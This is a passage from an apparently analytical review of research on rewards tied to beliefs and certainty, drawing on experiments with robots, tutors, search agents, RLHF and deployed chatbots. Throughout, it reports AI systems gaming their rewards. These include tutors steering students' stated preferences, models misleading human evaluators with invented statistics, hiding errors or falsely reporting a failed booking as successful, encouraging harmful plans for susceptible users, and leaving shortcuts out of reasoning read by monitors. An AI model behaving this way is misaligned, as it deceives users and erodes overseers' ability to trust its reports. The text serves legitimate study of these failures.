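| Policy does not see the spread | 0.90 | 20.4 | 0.37 | 1.26 |
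| No stopping on the spread | 0.92 | 22.5 | 0.35 | 1.20 |

With the student's reward, the log-likelihood worsens by 0.46 nats, so the final belief typically gives the truth about 37% less probability density. Shi and colleagues call this direct evidence of reward hacking and the worst such decline of any version, but their table lists a larger decline, 1.74 nats, for training without the filter.

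The first claim is too strong as well. Shi and colleagues inferred from the worse scores that the robot was exploiting the student, but nobody observed it doing so, and every other change they made also lowered success. Keeping the particle filter after training lowered success slightly more than the student's reward did, although by then the robot was no longer learning and could not have learned to game anything. Small differences in success may also mean little, because a second table, on the number of particles, gives the default setting a success rate of 0.92 instead of 0.95, with the same path length, location error and log-likelihood.

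A run counts as a "success" if the spread fell below the threshold in time, whether or not the robot had found the source. A robot that had learned to create false certainty should therefore succeed more often while its errors grow. With the student's reward, the errors grew but the robot succeeded less often. The results would better fit a robot that moved the student's belief back and forth, because this delays certainty and lengthens the path. A reward that was merely noisy would also fit the results better.

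The log-likelihood is more informative than the success rate. Compared with replacing the KL reward, basing it on the student produced slightly more certainty (0.89 against 0.87) and a slightly worse log-likelihood (1.58 against 1.47), as would be expected from gaming. But the difference of 0.11 in log-likelihood is about one standard deviation of either result. Cutting the filter from 200 particles to 50 gave a log-likelihood of 1.51, almost as bad as with the student's reward, and the obvious explanation there is a cruder estimate. A direct test would run both estimators on the same training episodes and check whether the reward computed from the student kept rising while the reward computed from the filter fell.

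The experiment supports the practical advice to compute the reward with the filter. Across seven kinds of field, the full system succeeded in 63% to 96% of episodes and beat its closest rival, GMM-IG, in each. Shi and colleagues call that lead statistically significant, but the two methods' average ranks differ by only 1.0, and their test requires a difference of about 3.0 for significance.

When they also tried several sources at once, success fell to 77% with two, 70% with three and 61% with four. A single bell curve cannot represent the belief that a source is in one of two places, and they acknowledge that the student may work less well in such cases. An agent rewarded by the student would have the most to exploit in these cases.

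### A tutor paid to recognise its student

No particle filter is available for a conversation. Wan and colleagues trained a language model to tutor simulated students, each of whom preferred either stories or hands-on activities. They simulated each student with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model instructed to keep to one style. After every turn, a separate seven-billion-parameter Gemma model estimated the probability of each style from the conversation. They kept this classifier fixed during training, multiplied the reward computed from it by nine, and added the result to an ordinary reward for good teaching.

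They defined six rewards. In the table, *u\** is the student's true style, and *p* and *p′* are the classifier's beliefs before and after the turn. The last four columns give the percentage of comparisons that the trained tutor won against a baseline tutor trained on the teaching reward alone. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged in which of two conversations the tutor adapted better to the student's style. It also judged separately, without being told the style, which conversation was the better lesson.

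| Reward for each turn | Formula | Adapts better: story students | Adapts better: hands-on students | Adapts better: average | Better lesson: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential accuracy | p′(u\*) − p(u\*) | 94 | 56.5 | 75.25 | 40.25 |
| Differential log accuracy | log p′(u\*) − log p(u\*) | 94.5 | 53.5 | 74 | 57.5 |
| Accuracy | p′(u\*) − ½ | 66.5 | 59.5 | 63 | 40.5 |
| Differential entropy | H(p) − H(p′) | – | – | – | – |
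| Entropy | log 2 − H(p′) | 0.5 | 96 | 48.25 | 64.75 |
| Information gain | D(p′ ‖ p) | 66.5 | 81.5 | 74 | 33 |

The first three rewards are grounded, since they use the student's true style. Wan and colleagues give no results for differential entropy.

After about 10,000 training steps, the tutor trained with differential accuracy learned to ask about the student's preference in its first turn. The baseline tutor never learned to ask. The classifier still beat guessing in the baseline tutor's conversations, mainly because some students volunteered their preference.

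### Talking for longer

On each turn, the accuracy reward is the probability the classifier gives the true style, minus 0.5. If that probability stays at 0.95 for ten turns, the agent receives 0.45 per turn, or 4.5 in total. Differential accuracy rewards only the change in probability from one turn to the next. Moving from 0.5 to 0.95 therefore gives 0.45 in total, however long the conversation lasts, because the intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping.

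During training, the tutor with the accuracy reward stretched its conversations, and fewer finished within the turn limit. The tutor trained on differential log accuracy learned that longer conversations earned it no extra reward. Both rewards compare the belief with the truth, so grounding a reward this way does not by itself prevent this kind of gaming.

Wan and colleagues add that the longer conversations were worse lessons, but most of the gap in quality seems to come from something other than length. Differential log accuracy beat accuracy in 81.25% of the comparisons of lesson quality, but the two rewards differ in both the logarithm and the subtraction. Plain differential accuracy, which differs from accuracy only in the subtraction, won just 54.5%.

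### Pushing students towards one style

The entropy reward led to a different failure, in which the tutor taught nearly everyone through hands-on activities. It adapted better than the baseline in 96% of comparisons with hands-on students, but in only 0.5% with story students. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and explain it as an attempt to make the classifier confident that the student belongs to one particular type.

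The reward gives the tutor no reason to ask about a student's style instead of steering the conversation towards one. Suppose one tutor asks each student, and the classifier then gives the student's true style a probability of 0.95. Another tutor steers every conversation towards experiments, and the classifier then gives "hands-on" a probability of 0.95 for every student. The classifier's entropy is 0.286 bits in both cases, so both tutors earn a reward of 0.714 bits a turn.

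Under differential accuracy, the tutor who asks gets a reward of 0.45 per conversation. The tutor who pushes gets 0.45 with a hands-on student and −0.45 with a story student, which averages to zero if the two kinds of student are equally common. Under the log version, the tutor who pushes gets 0.926 bits with the hands-on student and −3.322 with the story student, an average loss of about 1.2 bits.

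In one of the published conversations, a student tells the tutor that it loves stories and games and suggests a story about a video-game character. The tutor replies, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", and proposes building experiments. The student agrees and adds that it learns best by doing things, although it was still instructed to prefer stories. The classifier may have read the conversation correctly, but the tutor had changed the evidence by leading the student to state a different preference.

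The preference for hands-on lessons probably came from the teaching reward, which did not depend on the student's style, since nothing in the entropy formula favours hands-on lessons over stories. The baseline tutor already favoured hands-on lessons, since the two differential accuracy tutors beat it in about 94% of comparisons with story students but only about 55% with hands-on students. Wan and colleagues also blame the teaching reward, and they conclude that a grounded reward is necessary when the task reward does not depend on who the user is.

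The problem did not show up in the judgments of lesson quality. The judge preferred the entropy tutor's lessons to those of every other tutor in the study. With story students, it rated them above the baseline's 65.5% of the time, although the entropy tutor almost never adapted to those students better than the baseline did. An evaluator who did not know what the students wanted would therefore have chosen a tutor that ignored the preferences of half of them.

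The information-gain reward is not grounded either, but its tutor beat the baseline with both kinds of student. The tutor still leaned towards activities: against the differential-accuracy tutor, it won 83.5% of comparisons with hands-on students and 8% with story students. The entropy tutor's result may be so extreme partly because it was rewarded for certainty on every turn, which encourages it to make the classifier certain early and keep it certain. Differential entropy rewards certainty only once, so results for it could have separated this effect from the lack of grounding.

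Several features of the experiment could have exaggerated the pushing. The simulated students were small models that went along with almost anything, whereas a person who dislikes experiments may complain. There were only two styles, so pushing towards one worked half the time by chance. Wan and colleagues also selected saved versions of each tutor by first taking those with the highest intrinsic reward, which for the entropy tutor favours the versions that pushed hardest.

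In a second test with more varied users, a fitness adviser has to choose among eight exercise plans. Each user has 20 attributes, but only five matter for the choice. The 88% success rate reported for this test comes from a scripted adviser that asks fixed questions, so the evidence about trained models comes from the tutoring task.

### Searching for documents that help

A language model that answers questions with a search engine usually earns reward only for its final answer. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) give each search its own reward. Their method samples 12 answers from the model without documents and 12 with the retrieved documents. Another network groups answers that imply each other, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as the same answer. The belief in a group is the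 total probability the model gives to the answers in it.

They first define the gain as the fall in entropy across the groups, then point out that this can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. For training they use

r = log p(true answer | documents) − log p(true answer | no documents).

The true answer enters through the group that matches it. The table applies both formulas to a question with two candidate answers, in bits.

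| Documents | Belief in the true answer | Fall in entropy | Gain on the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.5 → 0.9 | +0.531 | +0.848 |
| Misleading and convincing | 0.5 → 0.1 | +0.531 | −2.322 |
| Confusing | 0.9 → 0.5 | −0.531 | −0.848 |

Hu and colleagues say that misleading documents produce negative gain, which discourages the model from retrieving them. With the entropy version, this is true only of documents that make the model less certain, and a convincing falsehood gets the same reward as a helpful fact. The grounded version penalises both confusing documents and convincing falsehoods, and it penalises the falsehoods more heavily.

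The full reward is one point for a correct final answer plus 0.6 times the average gain per search. On seven sets of questions, it raised the average accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model to 34.6%, from 29.9% with the final-answer reward alone. Weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 gave 32.7%, 31.5%, 30.4% and 32.0%. All of these beat the final-answer reward alone, but accuracy varied irregularly with the weight, which suggests that chance accounts for a point or two and that 0.6 may not be the best weight.

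WebDetective, a benchmark of long searches, provides a small test of how models handle misleading documents. The model trained with the gain reward was misled slightly less often than Search-R1, a comparable model trained on final answers (a rate of 0.337 against 0.364), but it forgot what it had found slightly more often (0.506 against 0.483).

The model being trained supplies both beliefs, so it could in theory earn more by lowering its no-document belief in the true answer. Raising that belief from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.848 bits, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.9 earns 6.49 bits. GRPO largely removes this incentive because the no-document belief is nearly the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels out when comparing two attempts that both search.

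The reward also compares every search with having no documents, not with what the model had already found, so as defined, a search that retrieves the same useful page a second time would score as well as the first. The reward averages over searches instead of adding them up, which keeps the model from gaining by repetition the way the tutor with the accuracy reward could.

### Other places to put the true answer

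*IG-Search* (2026) uses almost the same difference but replaces the no-document case with random documents. The reward is the log probability of the true answer given the retrieved documents, minus its average given the random ones. Using an empty context as the comparison performed worst, mainly on questions that need several searches. The same version of the model generates the attempts and scores them. *IG-Search* states that this reward is not information gain in Shannon's sense, since it concerns one known answer rather than a whole belief.

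*Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures what it calls "information gain" by comparing the retrieved text with the true answer, without estimating a belief. For short answers, the score depends on whether the text contains the answer word for word, and for long ones, on how much the two overlap. A model's overconfidence cannot inflate this score. But a page that mentions the right answer only to reject it would score as well as one that explains it, and a misleading page that omits the answer would score no worse than an irrelevant one.

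In *Dr. Free* (2026), the agent writes practice questions for a search model, along with answers and supporting evidence. A designated anchor model scores how much more likely the answer becomes with the full evidence than with the best shortcut, such as no documents or the result of a single search. This discourages questions that a solver could answer from memory. However, the reward uses the agent's own answer, and the evidence can be wrong. A question based on a false page could therefore earn a high reward if the page supports the false answer clearly enough.

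A related kind of training rewards finished answers for faithfulness, the share of sentences that a separate checker finds supported by the retrieved passages. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models raise this score by copying sentences from the passages instead of writing their own. Every existing method it tested raised the reward, but two language-model judges preferred none of the resulting models to the untrained one. Rewarding only sentences the model had written itself made the answers as good as the untrained model's and better than those from the other methods. The checker was not part of the model being trained, and copying raised the score without any error by the checker, because a copied sentence is supported by its source.

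### An agent that scores itself in a game

The game agent HORIZON has neither a separate scorer nor a grounded reward. In *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation*, Shih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built it for Lux AI Season 3, a competition in which two teams of spaceships play a series of five matches on a partly hidden map. Some of the map's rules change between series but not within one, so what a team learns in early matches helps it in later ones.

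HORIZON maintains a bell-curve belief about the hidden settings and a separate belief about whether each suspicious tile scores points. It receives a bonus whenever the entropy of these beliefs falls, and the bonus shrinks from match to match. The network that outputs the belief about the settings reads the same memory as the policy, so training the policy can change what that belief depends on.

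The bonus has a loophole that the hidden bit did not have. An agent can earn at most one bit of reward by becoming certain about a bit, but the entropy of a bell curve has no lower limit. Each halving of the spread for one setting lowers the entropy by another bit. If the reported spread shrank from 1 to 1/1,024, the agent would earn ten bits before weighting, even if the curve was centred on the wrong value.

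The training of the belief works against this. Shih and colleagues continually fit the belief to the true settings, which are available from the simulator, and this training penalizes a bell curve that is narrow but wrong. They use the true settings to train the estimator, not to compute the agent's reward.

Removing the bonus lowered the share of matches won from 72% to 66%. It also halved the improvement between the first match and the fifth, from 16 percentage points to 8. An agent that spent its matches inflating its certainty would probably not gain so much from the bonus, so severe gaming seems unlikely. But Shih and colleagues did not test for gaming, and a bonus can help overall even if the agent earns part of it by gaming.

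### Grounding and separation

The table sorts the cases by the two properties. A scorer is separate if it neither chooses the agent's actions nor supplies the belief the agent acts on.

| Case | Scorer separate from the policy? | True answer in the reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, filter's reward (Shi and colleagues) | Yes | No | Most accurate beliefs |
| Robot, student's reward (Shi and colleagues) | No | No | Less accurate beliefs, gaming inferred |
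| Tutor, accuracy (Wan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Longer conversations |
| Tutor, differential accuracy (Wan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Better adaptation |
| Tutor, entropy (Wan and colleagues) | Yes | No | Pushes students towards one style |
| Search (Hu and colleagues) | No | Yes | More correct answers |
| Faithfulness (*Copying Is Not Grounding*) | Yes | No, only the passages | Copying |
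| Game (Shih and colleagues) | No | No | More wins, no test for gaming |

The tutoring experiment gives the clearest evidence about grounding, because the classifier, the students and the teaching reward stayed the same while the formula changed. A separate, frozen classifier scored all the tutors, but the entropy tutor still learned to steer the conversation. The copying models also had a separate checker. Keeping the scorer separate prevents training from changing it directly, but the agent still chooses what the scorer reads.

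Grounding did not stop the accuracy tutor from talking longer, and it does not help if the agent can choose which fact the score refers to, as in the deliberate errors that Tan and colleagues studied. In the last step of training with the double Brier reward, their model answered selectively, giving one answer with a confidence of about 70 out of 100 and writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 on another question.

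The robot experiment is harder to use as evidence for separation because the student differs from the particle filter in two ways. It is shared with the policy, and it is approximate, while the filter is close to exact. Either difference could explain the worse results. A second student network, trained the same way but hidden from the policy, would show which one does. The answer matters most for conversation, where no one can write down the probability of each reply for each kind of person, so any separate scorer will be approximate too.

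## People as the estimator: experiments and deployed systems

Developers often train language models on human approval, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. The people giving these ratings rarely check whether the answers are true. Their ratings reflect what they believe about an answer after a few seconds or minutes with it, so the training rewards a model for making people believe its answers are good.

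In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many of these judgements and train a *reward model* to predict them. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If b is the evaluator's belief that an answer is correct, the training reward approximates b. An answer can raise b by being correct or by only looking correct, and the reward is the same either way.

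Information gain is high whenever a belief becomes more certain, while approval is high only when the belief favours the agent. None of the systems in this section was rewarded for information gain itself. But as with information gain, their rewards depend on a belief, in this case a person's, which the agent can influence through what the person sees. The person also seldom knows the agent's strategy, whereas knowing the strategy protected the judge in Bayesian persuasion.

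### Judging the work from its log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of evaluators who see only part of what happened. Let s be the full course of events and G(s) its real worth. The evaluator sees only an observation o(s), such as a log file, forms a belief B about what lay behind it, and values the result at the average worth under that belief:

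G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′), summed over possible courses of events s′.

They assume that the evaluator prefers one result to another with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference in estimated worth. With enough comparisons, RLHF then recovers the evaluator's estimate, G_obs, up to a constant, and trains the agent to maximise the average of G_obs instead of the real worth.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can send its error messages where nobody sees them. The numbers here are invented for illustration. An installation succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 1, a failure with a visible error message is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden message is worth −2 because the user finds out later. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log contains nothing about the installation, the user thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant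 hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, and so values silence at 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5.

| Policy | Real worth | User's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.5 |

RLHF favours hiding the errors, although this is the worst of the three policies. It stops doing so once the user thinks a hidden failure is more than 50% likely. If the user knew that the assistant always hid its errors, they would take silence as failure, and their estimate for hiding would fall to its real worth of −0.2. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, the evaluator's estimate of a policy equals its real worth on average when the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment.

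They call the assistant's behaviour *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it, relative to a reference policy, if the evaluator overestimates its results by more on average and also rates it higher. In *overjustification*, a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimation but lowers the true value of its results. Suppose another installation always succeeds, is worth 1, and leaves no trace in the log. The user thinks it equally likely that the assistant skipped the job, and so values the result at 0.5. If the assistant instead prints a long log that the user would prefer not to read, the true value falls to 0.8 but the user's estimate rises to 0.8, so RLHF favours the long log.

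Lang and colleagues prove that, if the observation depends only on the state and not on chance, an agent that RLHF considers optimal but that is not really optimal must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly optimal agent that RLHF would not choose. The reason is short. Write J for a policy's average real worth, J_obs for its average estimated worth, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the average over- and underestimation. Then

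J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The trained agent has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the better agent, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. This holds whatever the agent intends.

A more trusting evaluator does not solve the second problem, because an agent that skips the installation also leaves a silent log. When Lang and colleagues simulated an evaluator who was 90% sure that silence meant success, the trained agent skipped the installation.

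They also tried to correct for the evaluator's limited view by including the evaluator's belief when inferring G. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four of their test cases, and the corrected version found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to determine the answer. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off the error messages, so the evaluator's comparisons depend only on the average value of the two outcomes under their belief. If the evaluator considers the outcomes equally likely, someone who values both at 1 will give the same feedback as someone who values one at −3 and the other at 5, however many comparisons are collected.

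The correction also requires the designer to know what the evaluator would believe after every possible log. The model assumes that the agent cannot speak to the evaluator directly, so it does not cover cases where an assistant reports a failed job as done.

### Three minutes with a passage, ten with a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real evaluators. The models are small and now old, with seven billion parameters each, but the study is still valuable because the researchers had the correct answers for everything people judged.

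In the reading task, QuALITY, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through a freelance site, had three minutes to decide which option was right and could read the passage. In the programming task, APPS, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task, never showed anyone the same question twice, and did not tell evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

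For the reading task, one reward model was trained on the judgements of earlier evaluators, who had assessed the same kind of argument without a time limit. Another was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models on any topic. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the official set. This reward correlated more closely with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49). The correlation between one evaluator and another was 0.63.

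| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after (%) | Wrong answers approved, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rate in the last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the errors were on the same questions. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

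Carelessness does not explain the change. Evaluators of the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions, and evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. The change was also too widespread to come from a few gullible people, since 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained.

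The trained reading model invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative, and it defended wrong options consistently, whereas the original model had often contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on tests. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original model's program failed the first one.

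Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the flawed reward caused the damage, because optimisation alone did not produce it.

One objection to the programming result is that the researchers built the reward to share the evaluators' habits, so a model that learned to satisfy two easy tests was bound to satisfy people who write easy tests. The result shows what happens when the reward and the evaluator miss the same errors, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with commercial rewards. The objection is weaker for the Chatbot Arena reward, which came from users with no connection to the task and led to the highest false-positive rate of the three.

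The trained models' faulty programs were also hard to detect with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had built a probe to detect faulty programs in a model with a deliberately planted trigger, and it scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models, which nobody had trained to mislead.

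### When people see through it

Gaming a stand-in for human judgement does not always fool humans. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to predict what someone would say next in everyday conversations. Another language model of the same size judged each prediction against the person's real reply, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information.

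The judge's scores rose steadily to about 1.4, or about 1.8 when the model could write out its reasoning first. The average log probability that the model gave to the real replies fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 and −10.2, respectively. Two people then compared 100 predictions with the real replies, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural. They preferred the untrained model's reply 36.5% of the time and never preferred a reply from a model trained on the judge's score.

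The fall in log probability is weak evidence by itself, because training on any reward tends to concentrate a model on a few kinds of output and make every other reply less likely. The human comparison is stronger evidence. The trained models wrote long replies full of affirmations and irrelevant detail. A reply that covers everything has a good chance of including whatever the person really said, and neither of the judge's criteria directly penalised the padding. Comparing replies with the true answer did not prevent gaming here, because the judge made the comparison badly. When Gandhi and colleagues instead rewarded the probability given to the real reply, the log probability rose to −1.24 and people preferred the model's reply 49.75% of the time, about the rate expected if they could not tell the difference.

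Wen and colleagues' models exploited weaknesses that the reward shared with the evaluators. Anyone who read a few of the dialogue models' replies would have noticed a problem, because those models exploited weaknesses that only the judge had. A developer therefore gets the least warning when the reward imitates people well, since the people checking the outputs share its weaknesses.

### Finding the users who can be won over

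A model knows little about its annotators but can learn a good deal about a user from their conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model does with that information. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

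In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to raise doubts about the trip. This is a conversational version of Lang and colleagues' hidden error message. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful plans such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to give it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining, and larger Gemma models, up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

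Only the booking case clearly depends on a false belief. A user who wants to hear that a relapse is fine may fully understand a reply that says so. The rating then measures how much the user liked the reply, and training for approval can do harm without deceiving anyone.

Williams and colleagues next made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. The background descriptions portrayed those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the descriptions omitted these traits.

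Even a small group of susceptible users can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose ordinary users approve sound advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the susceptible 2% approve sound advice 20% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice gets an average approval of 78.8%, and giving everyone encouragement gets 11.6%. A model that identifies the susceptible users and encourages only them gets 80.2%, so training favours that behaviour. The developer sees approval rise by 1.4 points, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

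Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. The model trained with the 2% group scored the same on them as the original. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training set, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false reports of success, but the model began discouraging the user from travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

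Williams and colleagues also let trained models write private reasoning before they replied. In it, the models nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

The simulated users are the study's main weakness. They rewarded manipulation because the researchers had instructed them to, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would. Williams and colleagues reply that targeting can arise even if only a small minority of users reward manipulation. That is a fair point, but it does not establish how strong the effect would be in a product, where ratings are rarer and noisier.

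### Hearts and goodbyes

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the true answer or had written the users' preferences themselves, so they could tell whether an approved answer was wrong or a user had acted on bad advice. A company that trains on its customers' reactions lacks this information. Its customers are real people with their own purposes, and there are more of them than any laboratory study could include.

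*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to train its chatbot on heart-shaped "love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the reaction and combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. The "moderate" version gave the love reward a weight of 0.1 and the "aggressive" version a weight of 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They then randomly assigned real users to one of three chatbots.

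| Chatbot | Change in love reactions (%) | Change in helpfulness score (%) | Messages containing "bye" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No love reward | – | – | 0.72 |
| Moderate | +9.7 | −4 | 2.0 |
| Aggressive | +28 | −16 | 2.8 |

People often give a heart as they end a friendly conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have received one. Both trained chatbots, one moderate and one aggressive, learned to end conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one published example, the moderate chatbot answered a greeting with a farewell. The aggressive one sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even in reply to gibberish.

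The goodbyes cannot explain much of the increase in hearts. If a message containing "bye" is twice as likely as average to receive a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% increases hearts by about 2%, but the observed increase was 28%. Han and colleagues think a warmer tone accounts for most of the increase, and the gains were largest in role play, relationship support and casual chat. It is harder to say whether the warmer tone served those users better, because the 16% drop is in the score of a reward model trained on annotators' judgements, which is an imperfect estimate of helpfulness.

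Because assignment was random, this field experiment gives good evidence that the change in training caused the extra hearts. The evidence is stronger for the aggressive version than for the moderate one, whose 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 0.7% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

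The experiment did not measure what users believed. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. That correlation predates the training, and a chatbot that gets more hearts by ending conversations may weaken it. The researchers suggest that such behaviour could win short-term approval but reduce long-term use. They responded to the goodbyes by giving the love reward less weight, and left the problem open.

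### Do recommenders make people predictable?

Han and colleagues place their method in the tradition of recommender systems, which choose videos, posts or products for a user and learn from clicks, views and likes. Critics often say these systems make people more predictable, because predictable people are easier to satisfy.

A system rewarded for clicks can have an incentive to make users more predictable, even if predictability isn't part of the reward. Suppose a user wants sport on half of all visits and cookery on the other half, and the system can show only one of them per visit. Its best guess gets a click half the time. If months of sport change the user's taste so that sport appeals on 90% of visits, the system gets a click 90% of the time, and the entropy of the user's choice falls from 1 bit to 0.47. This is a milder form of the self-fulfilling bank forecast, where the prediction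 also ended up accurate.

But the click log would be identical, with the same rise in click rate, if the user had wanted sport 90% of the time all along and the system had only now discovered it. The log is also incomplete because, as Lang and colleagues note, users cannot react to what the system never shows them.

Williams and colleagues cite two earlier studies of recommenders as empirical demonstrations that maximising user feedback creates an incentive to influence people in harmful ways. They add that recommenders are normally retrained on the behaviour of people who used earlier versions, and that this loop produced manipulation in their own experiments. However, showing that the incentive exists is not the same as measuring a change in people's tastes.

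But behaviour can be highly predictable without any steering. Before anyone trained a chatbot on hearts, Meta's reward model predicted how the rate of hearts would change across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. That correlation is for averages over many users, and Han and colleagues warn that slower outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict. Still, accurate prediction alone is not evidence that a system has changed its users. A better test would randomly assign people to one of two recommenders and compare their choices in a setting that neither recommender controls.

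### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers also form beliefs about a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. They check this reasoning for *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the task. The person or program reading the reasoning is then an estimator that relies on evidence the model wrote.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning in a small training run that contributed to no released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions.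 The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures measure different things. If the 26% means a rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Mentioned shortcuts therefore fell by 10% while the telltale words fell by 61%, so the model may also have used fewer of those words when it did mention a shortcut. Anyone who tracked only the words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was going away.

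In a similar run by Google, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than ordinary training, caused the silence about shortcuts. The evidence is still only one small run and one comparison, and it depends on Google correctly recognising shortcuts from the solutions alone.

This can happen without the model planning to hide anything. A penalty on certain words makes those words less likely, but it doesn't make the shortcut less rewarding if the grader misses it in the solution. Cheng adds that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what appears in their reasoning, which may help them learn this faster than other models. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

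Wen and colleagues chose their rewards and Williams and colleagues wrote their simulated users, so a sceptic can always say that they built the failure in. That objection doesn't apply to Google's accident, because nobody there set out to produce silent shortcuts. But a company decides which of its accidents to publish, so this case doesn't show how common such accidents are.

### What carries over to rewards for certainty

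These results apply to information gain to different degrees in Wen and colleagues' two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose which of two options to defend. An evaluator who fully accepts the model's argument has a belief with zero entropy, so approval and certainty rise together. Rewarding the evaluator's certainty would therefore have encouraged much the same invented statistics. After the model was trained, evaluators did endorse more wrong answers with complete confidence.

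In the programming task, evaluators mostly endorsed the additional wrong programs with 75% confidence. An evaluator who would otherwise have been certain that a program was broken, but is now 75% confident that it works, gives far more approval. Their entropy has also risen from 0 to 0.81 bits, so a reward for certainty would have penalised the change. These confidence figures are only a rough guide because the payments encouraged evaluators to overstate their confidence. Claiming complete confidence was profitable whenever the chance of being right was above one in six.

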